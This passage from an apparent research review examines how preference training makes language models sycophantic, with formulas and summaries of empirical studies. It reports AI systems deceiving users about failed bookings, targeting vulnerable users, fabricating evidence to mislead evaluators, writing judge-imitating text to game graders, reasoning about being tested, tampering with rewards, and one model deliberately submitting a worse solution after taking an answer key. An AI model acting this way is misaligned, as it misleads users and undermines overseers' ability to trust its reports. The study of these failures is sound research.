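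The formula may explain part of Yang and colleagues' results. On the opinion benchmark, the models agreed with users 80 to 92 per cent of the time before preference training. At βΔ = 1, a starting rate of 92 per cent rises by only 5 points, compared with 24 points from the starting rate that gives the largest rise. This is only a rough guide, because the benchmark averages over prompts that may have very different rates.

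Yao and colleagues come closest to testing how confidence matters. They gave 13 model versions, from five families and several stages of training, multiple-choice questions with and without a user's wrong suggestion. They measured how strongly a model favoured its answer by its lead, the log-odds of its own answer over the one the user would suggest. The push is how much the suggestion reduces that lead. A push of 2 leaves the answer unchanged if the lead is 3, but makes the model switch if the lead is 1.

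When the suggestion "I think the answer is B" came before the question, the push differed by a factor of two or three at most between firmly and loosely held answers. The lead varied far more, so models switched much more often on loosely held answers. A user's suggestion thus resembles the constant βΔ in the formula, since it moves the log-odds by roughly the same amount from different starting points.

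Comparing base models with their released, trained versions tests the formula more directly. When the user objected without suggesting another answer, base models mostly kept their loosely held answers, while the released models gave up more than half of theirs. On the fifth of answers each model held most firmly, the base models almost never gave in, but the released models gave in 6 to 52 per cent of the time. Training therefore increased capitulation more where the models were less sure, as the formula predicts for light or moderate pressure.

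When the user objected by naming a wrong answer, this pattern did not hold in most of the families. OLMo 2 abandoned all of its firmest answers, and the released versions of Mistral and Llama 3.1 abandoned nearly all of theirs, but the released Qwen 2.5 kept about three quarters. Mistral's base model hardly ever abandoned its firmest answers. Amplification by a reward model can't be the whole explanation, because OLMo 2 already behaved this way after training on example answers, before any preference training. Heavy optimisation could in principle still produce a change this large, since moving a rate from 1 to 99 per cent takes a βΔ of about 9.

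None of this shows where the peak is. Yao and colleagues counted sycophancy only on questions that the model first answered correctly, which leaves out the side of the curve where it already leaned towards the user's mistake. A direct test would measure how often a model agrees with the user on each prompt before preference training, then check which prompts had the largest change in agreement afterwards.

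*Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) compared 14 models under 21 ways of wording a user's claim. Sycophancy was highest on the hardest questions, where a user's opinion also raised the models' confidence most. This fits the idea that uncertainty makes models easier to sway, but it can't confirm the formula, which is about how much training increases sycophancy. A model could be most sycophantic on the hardest questions even if training had increased its sycophancy more on moderately hard ones. Some of the apparent mistakes were also debatable, such as when the user named a broader or narrower category than the question asked for.

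### When raters can't check the substance

The peak formula holds Δ constant, but questions that are difficult for the model are often difficult for raters too. Raters give accuracy less weight when they can't check it, which raises the reward for agreement on the same prompts where the model is unsure.

Suppose the base policy agrees with 5 per cent of mistakes on easy questions and 40 per cent on hard ones. Raters spot the mistakes on easy questions, so the reward favours correction by 0.5, but on hard questions it favours agreement by the same amount. Training at β = 2 lowers agreement to 2 per cent on easy questions and raises it to 64 per cent on hard ones. A developer who tested the model only on easy questions would conclude that training had made it less sycophantic.

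Sharma and colleagues used 266 common misconceptions to test how difficulty affects the evaluator, ranking them by the probability Claude 2 assigned to each being true. For each misconception, they prepared a persuasive answer that endorsed it, a bare correction, and a correction with an explanation. The reward model used for Claude 2 scored the persuasive answer above the bare correction 95 per cent of the time. It usually scored the explained correction above the persuasive answer, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the persuasive answer higher 45 per cent of the time.

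Sharma and colleagues selected each persuasive answer from 4,096 attempts, while the bare correction gave no reasons, so the two also differed greatly in style. The 95 per cent figure therefore does not measure how strongly the reward model favours agreement, but it does show how far style can outweigh accuracy. The 45 per cent figure comes from a fairer comparison, although the ranking by difficulty used Claude 2's own assessments, which may have matched the reward model's.

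People showed the same weakness. Five crowdworkers, who hadn't written the prompts, judged each pair of answers without access to the internet. They tended to choose the explained correction, but did so less reliably as the misconceptions became harder.

Selecting among more answers didn't eliminate sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues drew 4,096 answers from a model instructed to be sycophantic and picked the one the reward model scored highest. On the hardest misconceptions, that answer still endorsed the falsehood about 75 per cent of the time. An ideal judge choosing from the same answers would have reduced this to about 25 per cent.

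### Stated opinions, confidence and expertise

On the conformity view, sycophancy should be more common when the user's opinion is visible, and it is. In *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025), models agreed with a user's wrong belief 63.7 per cent of the time on average when the user stated it, even without any argument for it. Rates for individual models ranged from 46.6 to 95.1 per cent.

Part of that effect may come from mentioning an option, whether or not anyone endorses it. Yao and colleagues included prompts that only mentioned an option, such as "One of the listed options is B." These prompts produced half to all of the shift toward that option that a professor's endorsement produced. Studies that compare a stated opinion with no mention therefore probably overstate how much models defer to opinions.

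The user's wording also affects sycophancy. In Yao and colleagues' tests, "I insist the answer is B" generally swayed models more than "I think the answer might be B". *SWAY* (2026), which varies the grammar of a prompt and how committed the user sounds, found the least sycophancy when users phrased their view as a question. In one set of tests with strongly committed questions, three Claude models shifted away from the user's view.

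Varying the user's stated expertise can help separate conformity from a sensible response to evidence. An honest agent will give an expert's opinion more weight than a novice's, while an agent that knows the user's opinion and aims only to match it will repeat it in either case. *When Truth Is Overridden* found that describing the user as a beginner, an intermediate or an advanced learner changed the rate of agreement by at most 4.4 per cent in any model, as expected if the models were only matching the user's opinion.

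*Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* suggests that where rater-directed behaviour peaks depends on the question. When the user's opinion was correct, citing an outside source and sounding confident mattered most on the hardest questions. An honest agent would behave this way too, since it has more reason to rely on others when it knows little.

Yao and colleagues varied the speaker and found that credibility had some effect: a professor moved models more than a stranger who "gets these things wrong almost every time". But a user who insisted on an answer moved them more than a professor who specialised in the topic, which is hard to justify as a response to evidence and looks like deference to the person asking. Yet the order was mostly the same in base models. When they compared base models with their released versions on ten pairs of prompts across four datasets, the direction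 of the difference matched in 196 of 200 cases. Later training greatly increased the effect of both the user and the professor in OLMo 2, Qwen 2.5 and Mistral, but the models already deferred more to the insistent user before any rater had scored an answer.

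## Whether trained models adapt to the particular evaluator

People who flatter at work usually know whom they are flattering. In Robin and colleagues' experiment, workers who learned a manager's opinion of a painting or a piece of reggae shifted their own opinions towards it. A policy trained on thousands of people's ratings might likewise learn to adapt to each rater, or it might flatter everyone alike.

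A model with a fixed habit treats every user alike, so it does not adapt to the evaluator at all. A model with a triggered habit shows it only when the prompt contains a cue that was associated with high rewards in training. A model that reasons about its evaluator could go further and adjust to one it has never encountered. Ordinary tests will usually catch a fixed habit, but they can miss a triggered one if their prompts don't contain the cue.

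### Learning whom to encourage

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained the small model Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users, most of them played by the same kind of model. In one setting, the users told a chatbot therapist that they were tempted to do something harmful, such as abusing drugs. Most rewarded sound advice, but a minority, whom the researchers call gameable, rewarded encouragement. Each conversation included background on the user, which implied that gameable users were gullible or relied too heavily on the therapist and that the others made their own decisions.

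Even when only 2 per cent of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The effect showed little sign of fading as the share got smaller. This is because the formula for the optimal policy applies to each prompt separately, so the best response to a gameable user depends on what that user rewards, not on how many such users there are. When they are rare, training has fewer examples to learn from but still moves towards the same policy.

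A model can adapt to gameable users only if it can recognise them. Suppose these users reward encouragement by 2 units more than sound advice, and everyone else rewards sound advice by 1 unit more. Suppose also that 90 per cent of gameable users show some sign of this in what they write, but so do 5 per cent of the others. If 2 per cent of all users are gameable, only 27 per cent of those who show the sign are gameable, and sound advice still gets a higher average reward from that group. If just 1 per cent of the others showed the sign, 65 per cent of the group would be gameable, and encouragement would get a much higher average reward.

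In Williams and colleagues' study, the cues that distinguished gameable users from others were unusually clear because a language model had written the users' backgrounds for the experiment. The trained model still targeted gameable users when their backgrounds no longer described them as gullible. This suggests that it relied on whatever differed between the two groups and did not need to recognise gullibility specifically.

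When 2 per cent of users were gameable, the trained model scored the same on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity as it had before training. Reading conversations would detect the change in its behaviour better, but a developer who read 100 at random would still have a 13 per cent chance of seeing none with a gameable user.

Williams and colleagues think paid raters are harder to target, because a model generally knows nothing about the person who will score it and can learn only what works on average. The exception is when raters hold the conversation themselves, as they did for the hh-rlhf dataset, because their messages reveal something about them.

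Training can also adapt a model to a change of judge without any cue. In another setting, a chatbot had to book tickets with a tool that failed, and it learned to tell users, who couldn't see the failure, that the booking had gone through. When the researchers had a second model remove harmful conversations before training, the chatbot stopped lying but learned to talk users out of booking instead. A scheming employee might respond to a new rule in the same way, but here training only had to keep the conversations that got past both the users and the second model.

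### When the policy can't tell users apart

Most people who want to hear that they are right don't say so. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, studied this case with RLVER, an existing method for training empathetic chatbots. A language model plays the users and scores how they feel after each conversation, and that score is the chatbot's reward. In the standard version, 24.6 per cent of the simulated users privately want to be told that they did nothing wrong.

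The researchers trained a small Qwen model several times, varying this share from zero to 50 per cent. They then tested it on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's readers had found half of the posters at fault.

If the policy has no information about what a user wants, it can respond only to the average preference across users. When a share $s$ of users are validation-seekers, who reward endorsement by $u$, and the rest don't care, endorsing anyone raises expected reward by $su$. Endorsement should then rise for all users as $s$ grows, and it did. Each additional 10 percentage points of validation-seekers raised the model's endorsement of at-fault posters by 3 to 4 points. With no validation-seekers, endorsement stayed at its initial level.

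The model might have stopped noticing who was at fault, or it might have noticed just as well and endorsed more people anyway. Zhang and colleagues separated the two with signal-detection theory. Let $H$ be the share of blameless posters whom the model endorses and $F$ the share of at-fault ones, and let $z$ convert each share into the matching point on a standard bell curve. Then

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,\big[z(H)+z(F)\big]$$

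Here $d'$ measures how well the model tells the groups apart, and $c$ measures its threshold for endorsing anyone. Before training, $H$ was 61 per cent and $F$ was 34 per cent, so $d'$ was about 0.69 and $c$ about 0.07. Raising the share of validation-seekers from zero to half lowered $c$ by 0.46 and raised $d'$ slightly, by 0.12. Applying those changes to the starting rates gives an $H$ of 79 per cent and an $F$ of 50 per cent. The model still separated the groups, but it told half of the people in the wrong that they were fine, up from a third.

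Endorsing posters was a fixed habit that asking for honesty hardly changed. When posters asked to be told if they were in the wrong, endorsement of those at fault still rose by 11 points, compared with 13 for posters who didn't ask.

When the training prompts stated each user's goal, however, the model endorsed at least 96 per cent of validation-seekers, whether or not they were at fault, and endorsed other at-fault posters less often than it had before training. Similar training therefore produced either a habit applied to all users or one triggered by the user's goal, depending on the information in the prompt. The standard prompts gave little indication of that goal. Guesses based on the opening message had a balanced accuracy of 63 per cent, where chance is 50. If those guesses were equally accurate for both groups, 36 per cent of the users identified as validation-seekers would be validation-seekers,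 compared with 25 per cent of all users.

It is unclear whether the cue has to be meaningful for targeting to occur. In one run, the researchers marked each type of user with an arbitrary tag and saw no targeting, but the model in that run had settled on a different way of earning reward.

Zhang and colleagues used small models and simulators from a single family, and several effects varied between runs. One of the two models that judged the answers also played the users, although the other judge and two human annotators largely agreed with it. Zhang and colleagues also tested empathetic chatbots released by other groups. When at-fault posters asked for honesty, five of the six usable chatbots endorsed them more often than the corresponding base models did. This is weaker evidence than the controlled runs because those chatbots differ from their base models in many ways besides the mix of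 users.

### Fitting the argument to the person

A model can also adapt to someone whose reactions never trained it. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) had 15 language models act as companies' chat assistants. For each of 540 everyday choices, they found the option a model normally recommended, then secretly instructed it to steer the customer towards the other one. Customers' messages came in pairs that differed by one sentence, saying, for example, that money was extremely tight or that it was no problem.

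Fourteen of the models pushed the company's option, and twelve used the customer's distress or money trouble to do so. The exception, GPT-6.1-sol, pushed the option in at most 2.1 per cent of replies. To measure targeting, Jiang and colleagues looked at how much the instruction increased the models' use of a customer's situation as a sales argument. They then compared the increase for customers with a vulnerability to the increase for customers in the opposite situation. Across the nine open models, the increase was 10.4 percentage points larger for customers with money trouble and 6.7 points larger for customers in distress.

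This means the models can already fit an argument to a person, so training on ratings would only need to make them do so more often. The behavior isn't quite influence activity, because the customers didn't score the models and the company had supplied the goal.

However, the models didn't target customers very shrewdly. They were 3.4 points less likely to use a customer's ignorance than a customer's expertise, and whether the customer had anyone to talk to made no difference. A salesperson looking for vulnerable customers would probably have exploited both ignorance and isolation. But Jiang and colleagues counted only replies that used the customer's situation as a reason or as pressure, and a model can mislead an uninformed customer without mentioning the lack of knowledge.

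### From flattery to tampering

A model that learns to flatter its evaluator might go on to interfere with the evaluation, though that is a much larger step. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, Denison and colleagues (2024) examined whether models progress from sycophancy to reward tampering, meaning changes to the process that produces the reward. According to Williams and colleagues, the study relied on carefully crafted training curricula and found such behaviour only in very rare cases. It is therefore early evidence that this progression is possible, but little evidence that ordinary training on ratings causes it.

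Williams and colleagues found a more limited spread of harmful behaviour in their own models. Behaviour learned in one setting often appeared in others, but it was still aimed at users' approval, and the models did not tamper with the scoring process.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, concluded that OpenAI agents that attacked the company Hugging Face during an evaluation seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the scorer worked. Finding out whether such an interest in the scorer ever develops from flattery would take an experiment like Denison and colleagues', but with more ordinary training.

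### Reasoning about graders

OpenAI's post on metagaming defines it as reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the task's own story. OpenAI tracked this behaviour in the reasoning model o3 over part of the model's capabilities training. In alignment tests, the share of samples in which o3 said it was probably being tested for alignment rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent, although it had not trained on such tests. Metagaming also increased in a task where reasoning length stayed about the same, so longer reasoning doesn't explain the trend.

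Written-out reasoning about graders seems to be rare in ordinary use. OpenAI confirmed it in about 0.03 per cent of sampled ChatGPT responses and about 0.01 per cent of sampled conversations with its coding tool, Codex. Flattery is far more common in everyday chat, so such reasoning can't explain much of it.

Højmark and colleagues cite several examples of similar behaviour that Anthropic has reported in its system cards, the documents developers publish about a new model's tests. Early in training, snapshots of Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a grader would check and tailored their answers to it. Claude Mythos Preview obtained an answer key without permission, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". This is among the closest parallels here to an employee managing a supervisor's impression.

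In most of these examples, though, the evaluator is an automated or imagined grader. Working out what a test suite checks is a different skill from working out what a particular user wants to hear, and there is much less evidence that models have the second skill.

### Does the reasoning drive the behaviour?

A model's stated reasons may have little to do with why it acts. Williams and colleagues trained their chatbot therapist without any written reasoning, then asked it to think before answering. It almost always justified its harmful encouragement as good for the user, even when the researchers had written the user's background to make that justification as hard as possible. Training probably changed the model's answers, and the model then produced justifications to fit them. A researcher who searched its reasoning for talk of approval would have found little, although training had rewarded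 it for gaining approval.

Training can also change what a model writes in its reasoning. In a task that tempts the model to falsify records, metagaming fell from 54.9 per cent of samples late in o3's capabilities training to 2.7 per cent in the released model, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2 to 0.7 per cent. OpenAI can't yet say whether the model stopped thinking about oversight or only stopped writing about it. A grader that reads the reasoning would give a model an incentive to make it look better, and OpenAI has disclosed that graders accidentally saw the reasoning in some of its training. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis of the consequences.

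Changing a model's internal activity and seeing whether its behaviour changes gives more convincing evidence. Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic did this with Claude Fable 5. Steering the model's activations against its internal representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its training reward, so the representation influenced behaviour, at least on the tasks tested. But a triggered habit would also depend on a representation of its trigger, so even this result doesn't show that the model was following a plan.

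Another doubt is that the users were simulated. Williams and colleagues argue that only a small minority of real people would have to give such feedback, which seems right. But the model would also have to recognise those people, which is a harder condition to meet because real users don't come with a written description of their character. A chatbot that remembers earlier conversations would have more information about them. The researchers ran no trial with real users, which they say would have been very costly and, for these topics, possibly unethical.

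### Reflexes that look like plans

The post *models may behave differently in graded episodes*, on the forum LessWrong, distinguishes "reward-instilled reflexes" from "flexible reward-pursuit". One of its examples is Claude Opus's habit of making its work look more successful than it is. The post reports that it was easy to get Opus to accept that a user dislikes this, but nearly impossible to get it to stop. A model trying to please the user would have stopped, and so would one trying to convince a gullible judge that the user was pleased.

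One of the researchers behind the metagaming post objected in the comments that this argument relies too heavily on personal experience, and pointed to Højmark and colleagues' finding that models follow what they believe the grader wants. The criticized post's author replied that they already accepted that finding and had said in the post that whether people see such habits depends on the context. The researcher thought this claim was far weaker than the impression the post gives. The weaker claim fits the evidence better than either extreme, though, and Højmark and colleagues also think reward-seeking can vary between kinds of task.

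### An experiment on flattery

To study flattery, researchers could adapt Højmark and colleagues' method of changing a model's beliefs with invented documents. Stating the evaluator's preference in the prompt would be risky, because in one of their examples a model treated the grader's stated preference as a trap and deliberately went against it.

In one possible experiment, researchers train a policy on ratings from nurses, who reward reassurance about their draft letters, and engineers, who reward criticism. The policy learns to reassure the nurses. The researchers then train two copies on invented documents stating that a separate panel now scores the nurses' conversations. In the first copy's documents, the panel rewards criticism and the nurses still want reassurance. In the second copy's documents, the panel rewards reassurance and the nurses have come to want criticism. Neither copy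 receives any further ratings.

| What drives the policy | First copy: panel rewards criticism | Second copy: panel rewards reassurance |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed habit | Reassures everyone | Reassures everyone |
| A habit triggered by nurses | Reassures nurses only | Reassures nurses only |
| A plan to win the panel's approval | Criticises nurses' letters | Reassures nurses |
| An aim of giving users what they want | Reassures nurses | Criticises nurses' letters |

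Separating the panel from the nurses matters because otherwise a policy that serves its users would look the same as one that seeks approval. It would also help to include a profession that never appeared in training, since the policy could not have learned a habit for it.

The effect could be partial. If the first copy reassured nurses 65 per cent of the time and the second 85 per cent, beliefs about the panel would have shifted the answers by 20 percentage points on balance, and habit would probably explain most of the rest. No difference would be harder to interpret, because Højmark and colleagues found that models could recall the invented facts when asked directly but didn't always use them in a task. The researchers would therefore need a third policy, deliberately trained to please whoever scores it, to confirm that the method can detect a plan when there is one.

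## Whether training for approval displaces correct answers

Flattery takes a language model almost no effort, so it isn't obvious why learning to please raters would make its answers less accurate. An employee who spends time pleasing a supervisor has less time for work. For the same mechanism to apply to a language model, flattery would have to use up some limited resource that the model also needs for answering correctly.

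### When rewarding one task harms another

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) studied workers with several duties, only some of which the employer can measure. One example is a dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drill pupils in what the tests cover and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and clear writing.

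Who is right depends on whether the duties compete. Let $t_1$ be the teacher's effort on basic skills, which the tests measure, and $t_2$ the effort on higher-order thinking, which they don't. $B_1$ and $B_2$ are the values of an extra unit of each to the school. $C_{12}$ is how much more costly each kind of effort becomes when the teacher does more of the other, and $C_{22}$ is how quickly higher-order teaching becomes more costly as the teacher does more of it. If the tests measure basic skills without error, the best bonus for each unit of $t_1$ is

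$$B_1 - B_2\,\frac{C_{12}}{C_{22}}$$

The school should offer a smaller bonus when the duties compete for the same hours ($C_{12}$ is positive) and a larger one when progress in one duty makes the other easier to teach ($C_{12}$ is negative).

Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people will do a certain amount of work without any bonus because they enjoy it. Suppose the teacher's cost, after subtracting this enjoyment, is $\tfrac12 t_1^2 + \tfrac12 t_2^2 + c\,t_1t_2 - t_1 - t_2$. A bonus of 0.5 on basic skills then has these effects:

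| | Basic skills | Higher-order thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Duties compete ($c = 0.5$) | 0.67 → 1.33 | 0.67 → 0.33 |
| Duties are unrelated ($c = 0$) | 1.00 → 1.50 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| Duties help each other ($c = -0.5$) | 2.00 → 2.67 | 2.00 → 2.33 |

If the duties compete and higher-order thinking is worth twice as much to the school, the best bonus is zero. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove a more extreme result for a building contractor whose time on one part of the job comes directly out of another. If careful work is essential but the homeowner can't measure it, any reward for finishing on time makes the contractor abandon careful work completely, so the homeowner should pay a fixed price.

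The human ratings used in training measure whether an answer looks right to the rater, but not whether it is right in ways the rater can't check.

### What a model could run short of

Training penalises a policy for moving away from the base policy, so distance is one candidate for the scarce resource. Suppose that the persuasiveness and the quality of the base policy's answers both follow bell curves with a variance of 1, and that the correlation between them is ρ. If raters reward each unit of persuasiveness by $k$ and can't see quality at all, the optimal policy is more persuasive by $\beta k$, and its average quality changes by

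$$\beta\,\rho\,k$$

The penalty corresponds to the teacher's cost, with $C_{12}/C_{22}$ equal to −ρ. Two traits therefore compete if the base policy rarely shows them together, and reinforce each other if it often does. When $\beta k$ is 1, a correlation of 0.5 raises quality by 0.5, and a correlation of −0.5 lowers it by the same amount. If the traits are uncorrelated, quality stays the same, so the penalty doesn't create a tradeoff between them.

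With a fixed number of attempts, selecting for persuasiveness weakens selection for quality. Suppose a developer draws 12 answers and keeps the one with the highest score, and that persuasiveness and quality are unrelated. If the score depends only on quality, the chosen answer is on average 1.63 standard deviations better than a typical one. If both traits have equal weight, the advantage falls to 1.15, and if persuasiveness has twice the weight of quality, it falls to 0.73. The chosen answer is still better on average than an unselected one, so the limit on attempts slows improvement but can't make quality fall.

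When answers have a word limit, a sentence of reassurance can displace a warning, but without a limit the answer can grow to include both.

Training steps are less clearly limited than hours, because one update can strengthen several habits at once. However, persuasive writing can shrink the difference in reward between right and wrong answers. If raters approve 90 per cent of right answers and 50 per cent of wrong ones, being right raises approval by 40 points. If more persuasive writing lifts those rates to 95 and 85 per cent, being right raises it by only 10. A persuasive policy can therefore make its own evaluator less informative, which doesn't happen in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, where the test stays equally informative however hard the teacher works on it.

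### Approval and correctness measured separately

Wen and colleagues tested whether training for approval displaces correct answers on two tasks. In one, the model argued for one of two answers to a question about a long passage. In the other, it wrote a Python program to solve a difficult problem. They trained models with 7 billion parameters, then asked people to judge 250 outputs from before training and 250 from after, without telling them which were which.

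The researchers hired 35 people experienced in close reading to judge answers about the passages. They had three minutes per answer and earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each and could run the code. A fully confident verdict on a program paid $9 if it was correct and $1 if it was wrong. The evaluators therefore had a clear reason to be careful, unlike raters paid only for speed.

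Wen and colleagues used two rewards for the passages, a task-specific one that imitated people's verdicts on similar arguments and a general reward model fitted to ChatbotArena preferences. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two simplest tests. The false positive rate in the table is the share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted as right, counting only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training.

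| | Passages, task-specific reward | Passages, general reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval (points) | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False positive rate | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. With the task-specific reward, evaluators' judgments after training were less accurate than chance. Evaluators still used the full three minutes on the passages and spent slightly longer on the programs written after training, so they hadn't become lazier.

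The models invented evidence even before training, but it was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical. After training, the invented evidence was more convincing, and the arguments were less often self-contradictory. In one case, the model supported a wrong answer about open-access journals with made-up economic statistics, and an evaluator cited them as a reason for agreeing.

The trained model's wrong programs often passed every test that evaluators wrote. They also had fewer separate functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators relied on testing instead of reading the code. In one pair of wrong programs, the one written before training passed 58.3 per cent of the full test set, but its clear layout made the mistake easy to find. The one written after training passed all of the evaluator's tests but only 26.8 per cent of the full set.

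Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on true correctness. Correctness rose, while approval rose only slightly or even fell, and evaluators accepted far fewer wrong outputs than after ordinary training. This suggests that the original rewards, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused the problem.

The models were small, and the evaluators worked under time pressure. The reward for programs was only a substitute for human judgement, though it correlated with the evaluators' verdicts (0.59) almost as strongly as different evaluators' verdicts correlated with each other (0.63).

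### A replication that reversed the result

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll raise a more serious objection to these findings. They argue that major bugs made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. The code cut some inputs short, including about 35 per cent of the programming prompts. A model given only part of a problem will struggle to solve it, but can still learn to produce answers that sound right.

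They re-ran one of the three experiments, the one that used passages and the general reward. With a newer model, Llama 3.1, and minor fixes, the misleading behaviour disappeared, although the model still learned little. After they also fixed the main bugs, training appeared to make the answers much more accurate.

This removes much of the support for the middle column of the table. The other two columns are open to similar doubts, but nobody has shown that those results would also reverse. The models trained on true correctness did become more accurate, so they had enough information to improve somewhat.

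The task-specific reward model may also have lacked information. Wen and colleagues' summary of their training data lists its inputs as the question, the options, the answer and the argument for that answer, but not the passage. If that list is complete, the reward model could judge most arguments only by how they sounded. It would then resemble Holmstrom and Milgrom's tests, which do not measure higher-order thinking.

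### When the truth is unwelcome

A salesperson who admits that a television lacks a feature the customer wants will probably disappoint the customer, however well they phrase it. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) examined this conflict in a simulated shop, using models that an earlier project had trained to leave users satisfied immediately after a conversation. The user asked for a feature, and the assistant's information confirmed that the cheapest product had it, ruled this out, or left it unclear. The table shows the results for Llama-3-8B.

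| Assistant's information | Correct statements | Statements that the product had the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5% → 97.8% | 87.5% → 97.8% |
| Nothing known | 62.3% → 9.7% | 20.9% → 84.5% |
| Feature absent | 61.9% → 25.8% | 11.8% → 67.9% |

After training, more than 80 per cent of responses received the evaluator's top rating, which Liang and colleagues report as an increase of 48 per cent. They also estimated the model's beliefs from the probabilities it gave to answers on multiple-choice questions. These beliefs stayed largely intact, so the model seems to have become less likely to report the facts without becoming much worse at identifying them. An assistant can't truthfully say both that a television has a feature and that it lacks it, but either statement takes about as many words, so scarce effort is a poor explanation for the change.

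Accuracy improved when the truth was welcome, so the overall effect of training depends on how often users want to hear something false. When the three situations are equally common, training lowers the share of correct statements from 71 to 44 per cent. If the feature were present 90 per cent of the time and the other two situations split the rest, training would raise the share from 85 to 90 per cent. Accuracy would stay the same if the feature were present about 81 per cent of the time.

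If most of a developer's test questions have correct answers that users want to hear, the developer could see approval and accuracy rise together even though the model had become much less reliable when the correct answer is bad news.

Training also made paltering, which means using true statements to mislead, nearly twice as harmful to the value of buyers' choices.

These were small models trained for a narrow shopping task. In a broader set of 2,400 scenarios, training raised the frequency of paltering, vague wording, empty rhetoric and unverified claims by 8 to 10 per cent each, compared with 27 to 58 per cent in the shopping task.

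### More claims, and more of them wrong

Trying to persuade can also make a model less accurate when it has no unwelcome fact to hide. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with language models that tried to change their minds. Participants gave their opinions on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation. A web-searching model rated the accuracy of 466,769 claims, and its ratings of a sample agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers.

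In one experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues trained a reward model to predict which reply would shift a participant's opinion most, then had it choose from at least 12 candidates at each turn. For the open-source models, this increased persuasion by 2.32 points and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.22 points. Training instead on examples of successful conversations raised the share of accurate claims by 4.89 points, with no clear gain in persuasion.

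In Hackenburg and colleagues' study, false claims didn't displace true ones, because the model could make more claims overall. Under the combination of settings they estimated to be most persuasive, a model made 22.1 checkable claims per conversation, of which 29.7 per cent were inaccurate. The averages across all settings were 5.6 claims and 16 per cent. The most persuasive conversations therefore contained roughly 15.5 accurate and 6.6 inaccurate claims, compared with 4.7 and 0.9 in an average one.

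The inaccuracy seems to be a side effect of making more claims. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a large Llama model to use invented information, it made slightly more false claims but was no more persuasive. Across all conditions, they found no evidence that false claims were more persuasive after accounting for the total number of claims. A model that has to give 20 supporting facts is probably more likely to run out of accurate ones than a model that has to give five.

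Among models given the same conversational training, larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. The trade-off between persuasiveness and accuracy came from what developers selected for afterwards. However, these experiments rewarded changes of opinion, and a user may approve of an answer that doesn't change their opinion.

### Accuracy that rises and then falls

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tracked approval and accuracy throughout the training of a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on mathematics problems. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, supplied the reward by judging whether each answer was right. The researchers measured accuracy against an answer key.

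Approval and accuracy rose together at first. The model's accuracy started slightly below the judge's 66.7 per cent and peaked at 72.6 per cent, then fell while approval kept rising. Training directly on the answer key produced 77.3 per cent accuracy, so the model could have improved further when its accuracy began to fall.

The model had learned to write comments in its solutions as if it were the judge. By 30 per cent of the way through training, about 90 per cent of its responses contained such comments, and by 60 per cent nearly all of them did. The model also relied on mathematical shortcuts and declared problems flawed. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500, and its verdicts became less reliable indicators of which answers were correct.

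As the judge's verdicts became less informative, the reward favoured correct solutions less, much as in the example where being right gained only 10 points of approval. Kenton and colleagues tested this indirectly by training a critic to argue against each solution. The judge's verdicts then stayed informative for much longer, and accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent and held up. They suspect that the informative verdicts let the model keep learning mathematics instead of persuasion, but say they don't know the exact mechanism.

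Giving correct answers was often the easiest way to win approval. When Kenton and colleagues instructed a model to give wrong answers but still rewarded it for convincing the judge, it learned to ignore the instruction and solve the problems. Its peak accuracy was similar to that of a model not given the instruction.

When the judge compared solutions in pairs, as is usual in RLHF, the model learned to exploit it faster than when the judge saw one solution at a time, because the judge preferred solutions for reasons other than correctness. The judge was an AI system and the problems had definite answers, so results might differ with human raters or open-ended questions.

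### Questions the model can't answer

A reward that gives equal weight to accuracy and persuasiveness still affects easy and hard questions differently. Suppose each trait adds 1 to the reward, β is 2, and the traits are unrelated in the base policy, which writes persuasively 20 per cent of the time. It answers easy questions correctly 60 per cent of the time and hard ones 1 per cent of the time.

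| | Right answers | Answers that are wrong and persuasive |
|---|---|---|
| Easy questions | 60% → 92% | 8% → 5% |
| Hard questions | 1% → 7% | 20% → 60% |

Training for approval makes a model more persuasive on both easy and hard questions, but its answers improve only on the easy ones. Persuasion can also replace improvement when the prompt is truncated or the reward model can't tell right answers from wrong ones. This is consistent with the replication of Wen and colleagues' experiment, in which training improved accuracy once the bugs were fixed.

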